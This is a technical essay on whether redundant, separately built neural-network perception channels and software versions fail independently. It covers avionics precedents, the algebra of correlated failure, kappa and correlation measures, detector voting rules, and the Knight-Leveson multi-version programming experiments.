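# Do redundant learned perception channels fail independently?

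## Why aircraft use unlike channels, and the same argument for learned perception

Redundancy means giving a machine more parts than it needs, so that it can keep working if one fails. In dissimilar redundancy the parts also differ in design, in the hope that one design mistake will not disable all of them. Aircraft makers have used dissimilar redundancy in flight-control computers since the 1980s. Engineers of self-driving cars, drones and automatic landing systems now face a similar choice. Their machines perceive the world through neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, and these networks make mistakes. An obvious remedy is to run several unlike networks side by side and compare their outputs. Engineers call each complete path from sensor data to a comparable output a channel. The remedy works only if the channels mostly fail on different inputs.

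### Wear and design faults

Physical parts wear out. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001) lists vibration, humidity, temperature cycles and electrical interference among the causes, and notes that useful life varies between individual copies of the same component. Because of that variation, a duplicate part is a useful backup. Two pumps of the same design have different microscopic flaws, so they are unlikely to break in the same hour. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in that hour is 1 in 100 million.

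A design fault, such as a wrong formula or a forgotten case, is present in every copy of a program from the start. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains that engineers call the resulting failures systematic because a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. The failures still look random from outside because nobody knows which inputs will come next, but if an input triggers the fault, two copies that receive it will fail together.

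Identical copies get some protection from running slightly out of step. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, in which two loosely synchronised copies of the same software survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those faults occurred only in an exact internal state that the second machine was not in. Running out of step does not protect against a wrong formula for a certain airspeed, because both copies would use the same formula when they reached that airspeed.

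*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes cases in which redundant systems failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket that failed in 1996 carried two inertial reference units, which measure orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. When a number overflowed its storage, the active unit shut itself down, as designed. The backup had shut down a moment earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. In June 2020, all three primary flight-control computers of a China Airlines Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei, which disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without a similar event.

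In *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (January 1994), Lala and Harper considered the problem of random hardware faults "adequately solved". The main remaining threat was common-cause failure (their term is common-mode failure), in which a single cause makes several copies fail at nearly the same time. They wrote that plain redundancy was of "little if any utility" against it. They recommended combining mathematical proof, testing, recovery routines and unlike designs, but warned that an ambiguous specification could still introduce the same fault into every design.

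### What Airbus and Boeing did

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first civil aircraft with digital fly-by-wire control, in which computers turn signals from the pilot's stick into movements of the control surfaces. Ashmore and colleagues describe two types of computer on board, built by different manufacturers, one with a Motorola 68010 processor and the other with an Intel 80186. Each computer had a commanding half and a monitoring half that ran different software, so the two types used four programs in all. If the two halves disagreed by more than a threshold for long enough, the computer cut itself off and another took over.

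In *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (2006), the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris say that the development process alone gave a safety level they could reasonably consider sufficient, and that the second type of computer was an addition. This second type also does a simpler job, with fewer protective functions and less demanding comfort requirements, so the two types differ more than they would if two teams had coded the same specification. According to Littlewood and colleagues, certification of the A320 and its successors did not rely on the software diversity.

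Two flights gave Airbus engineers evidence that using unlike computers helps. On an A320, the air conditioning failed, the temperature rose, and both computers of one type dropped out because their batch contained a component that did not tolerate the specified temperature. The other type took over. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. The arrangement worked in both cases, but because the failures were in hardware, they are very little evidence about whether four separately written programs fail on different inputs. On that question, Littlewood and colleagues found only weak evidence from service. There were no reports of a catastrophe due to software design in such systems, and manufacturers had disclosed some non-threatening software faults.

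Traverse and colleagues also describe a difficulty in building unlike channels. As the number of electronics suppliers shrank, two design teams choosing parts independently became more likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore stopped relying on what its engineers call "random" dissimilarity and had the teams talk to each other and agree on different components.

Boeing began with a more ambitious plan for the 777, which entered service in 1995. Lala and Harper describe an initial concept of twelve processors of three types, programmed in three languages. The design shrank to nine processors, three unlike ones in each of three flight computers, with all the software in one language, Ada. Hill (1997), in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"*, had been Boeing's chief engineer for embedded software on the 777. He confirms that Boeing compiled common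 source code for three different processors, after long study, and adds that the change raised costs in the short term. (Ashmore and colleagues write that different teams developed the software for the unlike processors. Hill was responsible for that software, and his version is the safer one to follow.)

Littlewood and colleagues take Boeing's reason for giving up diverse software from *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*, by the Boeing engineer Yeh (1998). To keep versions separate, a company has to restrict communication between its software engineers and its system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements. A wrong requirement goes into every version, however different their code, while a coding slip affects only one. Boeing judged that diverse software would protect it against coding errors but leave it more exposed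 to errors in the requirements.

The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) gives a less tidy account, in which three software teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, kept asking for clarifications of Boeing's specifications, the work slowed, and Boeing finally had one team write a single program. The newspaper relied on an unnamed source, Boeing declined to be interviewed, and Hill later called its coverage biased and full of misinformation. But Yeh of Boeing, as reported by Ashmore and colleagues, supports the detail about the questions, writing that separate teams on an earlier Boeing project, the 7J7, had to ask so much about the requirements that their independence could not be restored.

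Boeing did keep the unlike processors, and with them unlike compilers, the tools that translate source code into machine instructions. Hitt and Mulcare mention the discovery of a design error in the arithmetic unit of a widely used microprocessor, which is a good reason for caution about chips.

### What a learned detector does

A detector takes a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of distance measurements from laser pulses) and outputs a list of objects. Each entry typically has a class (such as "pedestrian"), a box marking the object's position, and a confidence score. The rest of the system ignores entries that score below a chosen threshold.

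A perception network learns what a pedestrian looks like from examples, not from written rules. Developers collect a large set of images, called the training data, and people add labels by drawing boxes around the objects and naming them. The network's weights, often many millions of numbers, start at random values, and training adjusts them step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks from the same data.

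A miss is a real object with no matching entry in the list, and a false alarm is an entry that matches no real object. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases misses. Using two channels involves a similar tradeoff. A car that brakes when either channel detects a person will miss only the people both channels miss, but it will also brake for false alarms from either channel. A claim that two channels "fail together" therefore has to specify whether it means misses or false alarms.

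After training, a network's weights normally stay fixed, so the same image produces the same output. A copy of the network repeats the original's misses, just as copied software repeats the original's bugs. The fault is harder to locate in a network because there may be no wrong line of code. For example, the training images may have contained hardly any wheelchair users, or the labelling rules may have left out people behind glass.

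The joint failure rate of a set of channels is the share of inputs on which all of them fail. Suppose each of two detectors misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the joint failure rate is 1 in a million. If they miss the same pedestrians, the second detector adds nothing and the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Real pairs could fall anywhere between these two rates, or even below the lower one.

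### The argument in five premises

The case for safety through unlikeness runs as follows:

1. Developers build the channels separately, or build them in different ways.
2. Channels built like this contain different faults.
3. Different faults show on different inputs, so the channels' failures are independent, or nearly so.
4. The joint failure rate is therefore close to the product of the separate failure rates.
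5. Feasible testing can show all this.

The first three follow an informal belief about software that Littlewood and colleagues describe, in which diverse processes lead to diverse products, which then fail in different ways. At best, two versions would fail together less often than if their failures were independent, because each would be especially unlikely to fail where the other is weak.

Aircraft makers had trouble meeting the first two premises. The 7J7 teams were nominally separate, but their questions about the requirements connected their work, and the Airbus teams, when left to themselves, were tending to choose the same parts. Premise 3 can fail even where the first two hold. Two camera detectors may have quite different faults and still both miss a man in dark clothes on an unlit road, because the image contains so little information.

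The words "or nearly so" in premise 3 allow a joint failure rate far higher than independence would give. If two channels each fail on 1 input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 100 million. If the second channel instead fails on 1% of the inputs that defeat the first, most people would still call the channels nearly independent, but both now fail on 1 input in a million, a hundred times as often.

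Premise 5 is hard to establish by testing because confirming a low failure rate takes many tests. If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p, that chance must be at most 1%, which takes about 4.6/p tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that this means roughly 4,600 failure-free trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. The protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was put through a test of roughly 46,000 trials. The usual target for civil flight control is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which by the same formula would take about 4.6 billion failure-free hours to confirm, or more than 500,000 years.

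Premise 4 is appealing because it lets a tester run 46,000 trials on each of two channels, multiply the failure rates, and claim a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million, which would take some 460 million trials to show directly. But the multiplication is only as reliable as premise 3, and confirming premise 3 at that level by testing alone requires looking for joint failures, which again takes some 460 million trials.

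Aircraft designers never took premise 3 for granted in software. They did assume that random hardware faults strike redundant copies independently, as Lala and Harper say, and they built successful techniques on that assumption. For software, Airbus used diverse versions but still applied the full development process to each one, and Boeing dropped diverse versions. Ashmore and colleagues found that neither programme made any specific claim about how well its software diversity worked. Aviation's software standard treats dissimilarity as a supplement to its other requirements. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson contradicted the assumption of independent failures in 1986, and in 2001 Littlewood and colleagues called that assumption untenable.

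### A proposal for neural networks

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, April 2025) applies the argument to AI. Byzantine fault tolerance is a set of distributed computing methods that keep a group of computers in agreement even when some send arbitrary or deliberately contradictory messages. To withstand f faulty members, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members, and 2f + 1 of them must agree before a decision counts. Withstanding one faulty member therefore takes four members and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two members, at least one of which is sound, so two contradictory decisions cannot both pass.

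The proposal replaces the computers with AI modules that all receive the same input. Since identical modules could all fail in the same way, deVadoss and Artzt recommend different architectures, training data, algorithms and hardware, ideally from different vendors. They also count networks as diverse if they share an architecture but have different starting values or train on different subsets of the data. They describe ensembles of such networks, whose outputs are combined, as models that "make independent errors", which treats premise 3 as known.

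The guarantee of deVadoss and Artzt's voting rule holds as long as no more than f modules are wrong at once, but the theory doesn't predict how often more than f will be. With four networks, two wrong outputs exceed the limit, and three that agree on the same wrong output win the vote. Lala and Harper, who built flight computers using these methods, applied them to random hardware faults and wrote that no comparable theory existed for common-mode failures. The Space Shuttle, which deVadoss and Artzt cite as a precedent, also handled the two kinds of failure separately. Four computers voted, and because a software error could have affected all four, NASA added a fifth with separately written software, which the crew could switch to by hand.

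One example in the proposal is a self-driving car with five modules, some of which may use different sensors. Four classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag, one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The four are right in this case. But if the object were a person, and the four had learned from similar images with the same gap, the vote would overrule the only correct module.

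## What independent failure means and how shared error is measured

Engineers apply the word "independent" to development teams, designs and failures, which causes much confusion. In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) distinguish four kinds of diversity. Process diversity is a difference in how people develop two versions of a program. Product diversity is a visible difference between the programs, and fault diversity is a difference in the defects they contain. Failure diversity means that the versions do not fail in the same way on the same inputs, and only this kind protects anybody. A project manager controls the process, but engineers can hardly predict whether a decision about it will lead to failures on different inputs, and can only partly measure this afterwards.

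Two channels fail independently if the probability that both fail on an input equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. Knowing that one channel has failed on an input then does not change the probability that the other has too. Littlewood and colleagues note that this statistical sense of "independence" is, strictly, the only one with a formal definition.

Developing channels separately does not guarantee that they fail independently, and separate development may not even be the right goal. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a manager who tells one team to use a different algorithm from the other makes the two developments depend on each other, in the hope of making their failures less dependent. Airbus did much the same when it had its two teams talk and agree on different components. Building detectors differently does not guarantee independent failure either, since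 two detectors with no component in common can both miss a man in dark clothes.

### Independent on which inputs?

For a trained network, as for software, the randomness comes from which input arrives next. A channel's failure probability is therefore the share of incoming images on which it fails. This share depends on the mix of images, and so does whether two channels fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI models that write and check software, likewise treats independence as a property of a pair under a particular distribution of inputs. A checker can be independent of the author of one program but correlated with the author of another. A person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine.

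Suppose two detectors each fail on 30% of 1,000 difficult night images, independently of each other, and never fail in daylight. Their error correlation on the night images is zero. If 9,000 daylight images are added to the test, each detector fails on 3% of the enlarged set and both fail on 0.9%, ten times the 0.09% expected if failures were independent. The correlation rises to 0.28, although the detectors are unchanged.

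The failures in this example are independent given the kind of input, but not overall. Separate training is at best a reason to expect independence given the input, but multiplying overall failure rates requires overall independence.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one set of measurements of language models making rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same team, measured against the average for their question, were practically uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But the average errors of two different models on the same questions correlated at about 0.65 by outlier-resistant measures. Averaging more answers from one model therefore removes the scatter but not the shared error.

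### From correlation to joint failure

The step from error correlation to joint failure rate takes a few lines of algebra. For each channel, write 1 for an input on which it fails and 0 for an input on which it works. If both channels fail on a share p of inputs, each of these variables has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their product is 1 only when both channels fail, so their covariance is the joint failure rate minus p². Pearson's correlation, written ρ, is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

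joint failure rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² is the rate under independence, and the rest is the cost of correlation. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, use a close approximation, p² + ρp, to ask whether redundancy can spare developers an impossible amount of testing. For two channels that each fail on 1 input in 10,000, the formula gives:

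| Error correlation | Joint failure rate | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 100-fold |
| 0.6 | about 6 in 100,000 | less than 2-fold |

Gottschalk and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.01 as extremely weak and rare in nature, yet even that removes 99% of the benefit expected from independence. Their own small image classifiers had correlations near 0.6, even when the classifiers differed in data, architecture and starting weights.

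Dividing the formula by p shows why. Given that one channel has failed, the other fails with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which is practically ρ when failures are rare. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore the "nearly independent" case from the discussion of premise 3, and the pair can be at most about 100 times better than one channel. Improving the channels doesn't raise that limit if the correlation stays the same. If engineers cut each failure rate tenfold and the correlation stays at 0.01, the joint rate also falls about tenfold, whereas under independence it would fall a hundredfold.

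So premise 4, that the joint rate is close to the product of the separate rates, requires much more than a low correlation. For the product to be right within a factor of two, ρ can be no larger than about p, here 0.0001. A negative correlation would make the pair better than independent, but when failures are rare, the correlation can be only slightly negative. Two channels that each fail on 1 input in 10,000 and never fail together have a correlation of about −0.0001.

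When failures are correlated, adding a third channel helps less than it would under independence. Gottschalk and colleagues consider two channels whose failures correlate at 0.01, and whose joint failures correlate at 0.01 with the failures of a third. All three then fail together about 1,000 times less often than a single channel fails. If each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000, all three fail on roughly 1 input in 10 million, against 1 in a trillion under independence. Pairwise correlations alone do not determine how often all three fail together. If each pair fails together on 1 input in a million, all three might never fail at once, or might all fail on that same one in a million.

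### Wrong together, and wrong in the same way

Two channels can both be wrong without agreeing. If one network reads a 50 km/h sign as 30 and the other reads it as 80, comparing them reveals an error, and the car can be cautious. If both read 80, the comparison detects nothing wrong. Littlewood and colleagues mention that two failed versions may be detectable when their outputs differ, which is the principle behind the paired halves of an Airbus flight computer. Comparison doesn't reveal shared misses, because two detectors that overlook the same pedestrian both report nothing.

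In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare one model's answers on a clean image and an altered copy. They sort the pairs into five groups: right on both, right only on the clean image, right only on the altered one, wrong on both with the same label, and wrong on both with different labels. The same groups can be used to compare two channels on one image. A joint failure rate combines the last two groups. This suits a system that needs one correct channel, but it overstates failures for a system that only needs to detect an error, because two different labels show that at least one channel is wrong.

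How much this matters depends on how often the wrong answers coincide, and they can coincide often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 language models took a multiple-choice test. Models that got the same question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some agreement is expected by chance when a test has only a handful of options, and legal questions are very different from road scenes. Still, a system that relied on disagreement to expose errors would have caught few of these.

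### How voting trades misses against false alarms

The effect of a joint failure on the whole system depends on the rule for combining outputs. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes three rules for detectors. All three pool the boxes from every detector, then group those that have the same class and overlap enough. Nagao and Machida measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and require at least 0.5. The affirmative rule keeps every group, so a box from any one detector is enough. The consensus rule keeps a group if at least half the detectors contributed to it, and the unanimous rule requires all of them. With two detectors, one is half, so the consensus and affirmative rules are the same.

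This example uses three detectors that each miss 1% of pedestrians and each report a phantom pedestrian in 1% of empty scenes. Phantoms reported in the same scene are assumed to overlap. In the columns for a correlation of 0.1, the detectors are assumed to share a single outcome on a tenth of inputs and behave independently on the rest.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.1 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.1 |
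|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one detects | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 2.97% | 2.77% |
| At least two detect | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| All three detect | 2.97% | 2.77% | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

This modest correlation multiplies the misses by a thousand under the any-one rule and by about four under the majority rule. Under the unanimous rule, it slightly reduces them, because channels that miss the same pedestrian cause one missed detection, while the same misses spread over different pedestrians would cause several.

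*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves the general version. When failures are positively dependent, assuming independence underestimates the reliability of a system that needs every component to work. It overestimates the reliability of a system that needs only one, as with backups, where people most want to assume independence. For two components, the overestimate is exactly the covariance of their failures.

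Littlewood and Strigini say the any-one rule can work where the output is a yes or no, as in a reactor protection system in which either channel can order a shutdown, or where each channel detects its own failures and goes silent. A needless reactor shutdown is expensive, but a needless emergency stop on a motorway is dangerous, so a car's designers cannot accept unlimited false alarms to reduce misses. A steering angle is also not a yes or no, so the system needs a rule for choosing among the channels' values.

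In majority voting, a large group of models with shared errors can outvote a better minority. Bugaud found in *Hidden Clones* (2026) that the vote went against the best model when it was right on 2.5% of the questions in one benchmark, where 17 models, five of them from one family, answered questions about images. The same cause produced a larger loss on the law test, where the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%.

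### Agreement, correlation and kappa

The accuracies of two channels only loosely limit how often both are wrong on the same input. If each is right on 90% of inputs, both could be wrong on anywhere from 0% to 10% of them. To measure shared error, researchers have to compare the channels input by input, and they can summarize the result as one number in several ways.

The crudest measure of shared error is raw agreement, the share of inputs on which the channels are both right or both wrong. It rises with accuracy even when the channels fail independently, so high agreement alone is not evidence of shared faults. Two independent classifiers agree on 52% of inputs if each is 60% accurate, and on 98% if each is 99% accurate.

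Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters. They apply it to whether each answer is right or wrong, ignoring which wrong answer it is, and call the result error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For classifiers with accuracies a and b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of inputs by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Both are then right on 85% of inputs and both wrong on 5%, and each fails alone on another 5%. The joint failure rate is five times the 1% expected under independence, even though raw agreement is only 8 percentage points above chance.

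In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa using a model in which one classifier copies the other's right-or-wrong outcome on some share of inputs and behaves independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share copied, which is 44% here. For equally accurate channels, kappa also equals Pearson's ρ, so it can be used directly in the joint failure formula, where 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 gives 5% again.

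When the channels have unequal accuracies, Pearson's ρ and kappa give different values, and both can be misleadingly low. Suppose one channel fails on 1 input in 1,000, the other fails on 1 in 10,000, and every failure of the better channel is also a failure of the worse one. Under the any-one rule, the worse channel then prevents no misses. Yet ρ is only 0.32 and kappa only 0.18, because most of the worse channel's failures are not shared by the better one. Klein and colleagues prove that kappa is zero if exactly one classifier makes no errors in the test, and undefined if neither makes any.

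Researchers disagree about whether to use kappa or Pearson's correlation. Geirhos and colleagues leave out Pearson's correlation because they consider it an unsuitable measure of agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses it and rejects kappa because kappa mixes the frequency of errors with their dependence. They disagree partly because Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether people and networks recognise objects by the same strategy, while Kohli wanted to know how much a panel of language models gains from extra members. Pearson's ρ is more useful for a safety argument because it appears in the formula for the joint failure rate.

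A pedestrian's safety depends on the joint failure rate, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the channels fail independently. A joint rate of 1% could come from two independent channels that each fail on 10% of inputs, or from two identical channels that each fail on 1%. Dividing the joint rate by the product of the separate rates gives 1 for the independent pair and 100 for the identical pair. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses a similar scale, on which values above 1 mean correlated failure and values below 1 mean the channels fail together less often than independent channels would. Readers can calculate all these measures from any test report that gives both separate rates and the joint rate.

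### Counting objects instead of images

All of these measures require deciding what counts as one input. If a detector fails on an image whenever it makes any mistake in it, two detectors that miss different people in a street scene of twenty count as failing together, even though each detected everyone the other missed.

Nagao and Machida's measures count individual objects. For each image, the researchers list every real object and every false alarm from any detector. Coverage (Cov_OD) is the share of that list on which at least one detector is right, and certainty (Cer_OD) is the share on which every detector is right. Both are averaged over images. In their example, an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The older measures that count whole images give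 0 for both, because neither detector got the image entirely right.

Counting errors by image rather than by object changes the measured rate of shared error considerably. Nagao and Machida ran five different detectors on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. All five were wrong on 22.9% of images and 4.4% of objects.

They present coverage and certainty as the upper and lower limits on what any voting rule can achieve. For the five detectors, the range was wide, from 0.628 to 0.956. On mean average precision, a standard detection score that penalises both misses and false alarms, the five scored 0.563 under the affirmative rule, which accepts a detection from any one detector, and 0.410 under the unanimous rule. The best single detector scored 0.588. Only a rule that always picks the correct detector can reach the upper limit. If only misses count, the affirmative rule reaches it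 too, but it also accepts every false alarm.

Another weakness of coverage is that, by definition, a false alarm from only one detector joins the list as an item that the other detectors got right. In the example, if one detector also reported seven phantom objects, the list would grow from three items to ten, with only the dog still wrong for both. Coverage would rise from 0.67 to 0.90 even though neither detector had found the dog. Certainty would drop to 0.10, which is a good reason to read the two together. Averaging by image also gives far more weight to a lone pedestrian whom all the detectors miss than to one missed in a crowd.

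### How many independent voters a panel is worth

For larger panels, researchers often convert correlation into an effective number of independent voters. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is based on how much averaging reduces variance. The average of k independent votes has 1/k the variance of a single vote. If every pair of votes correlates at ρ, that fraction becomes (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, so the panel's average has the same variance as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes.

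Kohli applied this to nine language models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more models of the same sort would hardly have helped, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ, here about 2.6, as k grows. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose members are equally and positively correlated.

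Kohli also tested whether difficult items explained the overlap. He sorted the items into three bands by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within each band. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so the bands did not explain most of the dependence. This rules out only difficulty that people notice, because items that are easy for people but hard for every model would produce the same pattern.

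Other versions of the effective number use the table of correlations between all pairs of models to measure how much of the variation in errors follows common patterns. Kohli divided the number of models by the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the most common pattern, and got 2.16, almost the same as Kish's formula. Bugaud used all the eigenvalues and found that the 17 image models were worth 2.86 voters. Kohli's version would have given only 1.7 for Bugaud's data, because the strongest pattern accounted for 58% of the variation, so an effective number is hard to interpret unless its formula is named.

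The effective number of independent voters is also the wrong measure for rare joint failures. Two channels with a correlation of 0.01 count as 1.98 independent voters, close to the 2 that fully independent channels would give. Yet if each channel fails once in 10,000 cases, they fail together about a hundred times as often as independent channels would.

### Wrong labels and small samples

Every measure described so far relies on human labels, which are sometimes wrong. When a label is wrong, two channels that give the right answer are both scored as making the same error on that input. The effect is large if real failures are about as rare as labelling errors. Suppose two channels each truly fail on 1% of inputs, independently, and 1% of the test labels are wrong. Each channel then appears to fail on about 2% of inputs and both on about 1%, so the measured correlation is 0.50 even though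 the true correlation is zero. Wrong labels can also hide shared errors, for instance when an annotator and both detectors overlook the same cyclist.

The obvious remedy is to check the labels. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error that the models shared on each item by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause of the shared error. Without such an audit, a correlation of 0.5 between two very accurate channels is hard to interpret.

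The other problem is that small samples make kappa imprecise. Klein and colleagues noticed that researchers had been publishing kappa values without a margin of error. They estimate one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the test inputs, allowing repeats, and recomputing kappa each time. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. With 400 inputs, the interval was still about 0.2 wide. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with human observers, the interval for every network overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The reanalysis still supported the broad finding that people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble a network's, but it did not support the finer ranking of networks.

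They advise using at least 1,000 inputs on which the classifiers are about 75% accurate, and never more than 90%. When accuracy is nearly perfect, small samples also make the estimate of kappa too low, so channels look more independent than they are. This advice is hard to follow for driving and flying, where an acceptable channel has to be far more than 90% accurate. Testing on harder images would lower accuracy, but as the night and daylight images showed, the correlation on a harder set may differ from the correlation on the road.

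If two channels each fail once in a test of 10,000 images, the measured correlation is 1 if they fail on the same image and practically 0 if they fail on different ones. Bootstrapping cannot correct the second result, because resamples of data with no joint failures will have none either, and the confidence interval will be misleadingly narrow. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

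## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

Joint failures are easiest to count when many programs do the same small job and a computer can check every answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) set up such a test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine and received 27 programs. Each program read simulated radar echoes, computed 240 intermediate results, and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile.

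Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work and answered their questions only by email. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that the entry test would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had gone through several million tests in an earlier project. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

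Each of the 27 programs was reliable on its own. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the mean failure rate was 0.0007. If failures were independent, these rates would lead to at least two programs failing together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was stronger than that level suggests, since the observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected count.

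By their counts, two different programs picked at random failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with fewer than 0.4 if their failures had been independent. The joint failure formula then gives an error correlation of only about 0.02. A system that needed just one of the two to be right would still have failed some 54 times less often than a single program. Littlewood and colleagues put the average improvement from majority voting among three programs at only about tenfold, and note that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

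### The dispute over method

Knight and Leveson's experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of one program and a voter picks the majority output. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA was the method's leading advocate, and most of the criticism of the experiment came from him and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

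Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. His own group at UCLA had six teams write flight-control software in six languages, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that this count is irrelevant to independence because the UCLA group reported faults, not how often the programs failed on the same input. They also defended the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment by John Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly's 100 test cases may have been deliberately hard.

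The critics also said the problem was too small to allow diverse solutions, since its specification ran to 6 pages and the UCLA project's ran to 64. Knight and Leveson replied that many of the extra pages prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves teams less room to differ. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected that when a majority of versions fail, they do harm only if they agree on the same wrong output. Knight and Leveson had counted every majority failure, reasoning that a system has also failed if it produces no output when it should. Counting them all is right for a flight computer that must keep flying the aircraft, but less appropriate for a machine that can safely stop.

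The reply is weakest on the programmers' inexperience. Twenty-one of them had worked for less than a year outside their degree courses, and Knight and Leveson say little more in response than that the UCLA experiments also used students. They also mention that a participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that caused failures on the same inputs as the errors of a student with none.

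*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a replication with twenty versions of an aerospace program, which sixty programmers from four universities had developed and certified. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled UCLA's, and Kelly himself was on the team. On average, single versions failed on 0.6% of 921,000 inputs and groups of three on 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement, but the failures were again not independent. This made it hard to argue that the first result came from a careless method.

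*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* gives the critics some support. It describes twenty programs, apparently the same ones, in which testers found 61 distinct faults. Fewer than 12% of these faults showed any positive correlation. Some shared faults appeared in as many as 14 programs, but most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Better testing would not necessarily have made the failures independent, however, because programs with quite different faults can also fail together.

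### Different faults, same inputs

Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, traced failures in the NASA programs to the misconceptions behind them. The programs estimated acceleration from redundant sensors and had to identify the faulty ones. Two teams assumed that a vector of length one keeps that length when converted to non-perpendicular axes. Another team assumed that a small rotation leaves a vector's components unchanged. These are different mistakes in different calculations, but both tend to cause failures when the sensors are badly misaligned or the permitted error is very small, so programs containing them failed on many of the same inputs.

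Walker and Caglayan attribute the correlated failures of 14 pairs of programs to related misconceptions. They list another 17 pairs in which unrelated errors made both programs fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had been puzzled to find that faults in unrelated parts of the code did the same in their own programs.

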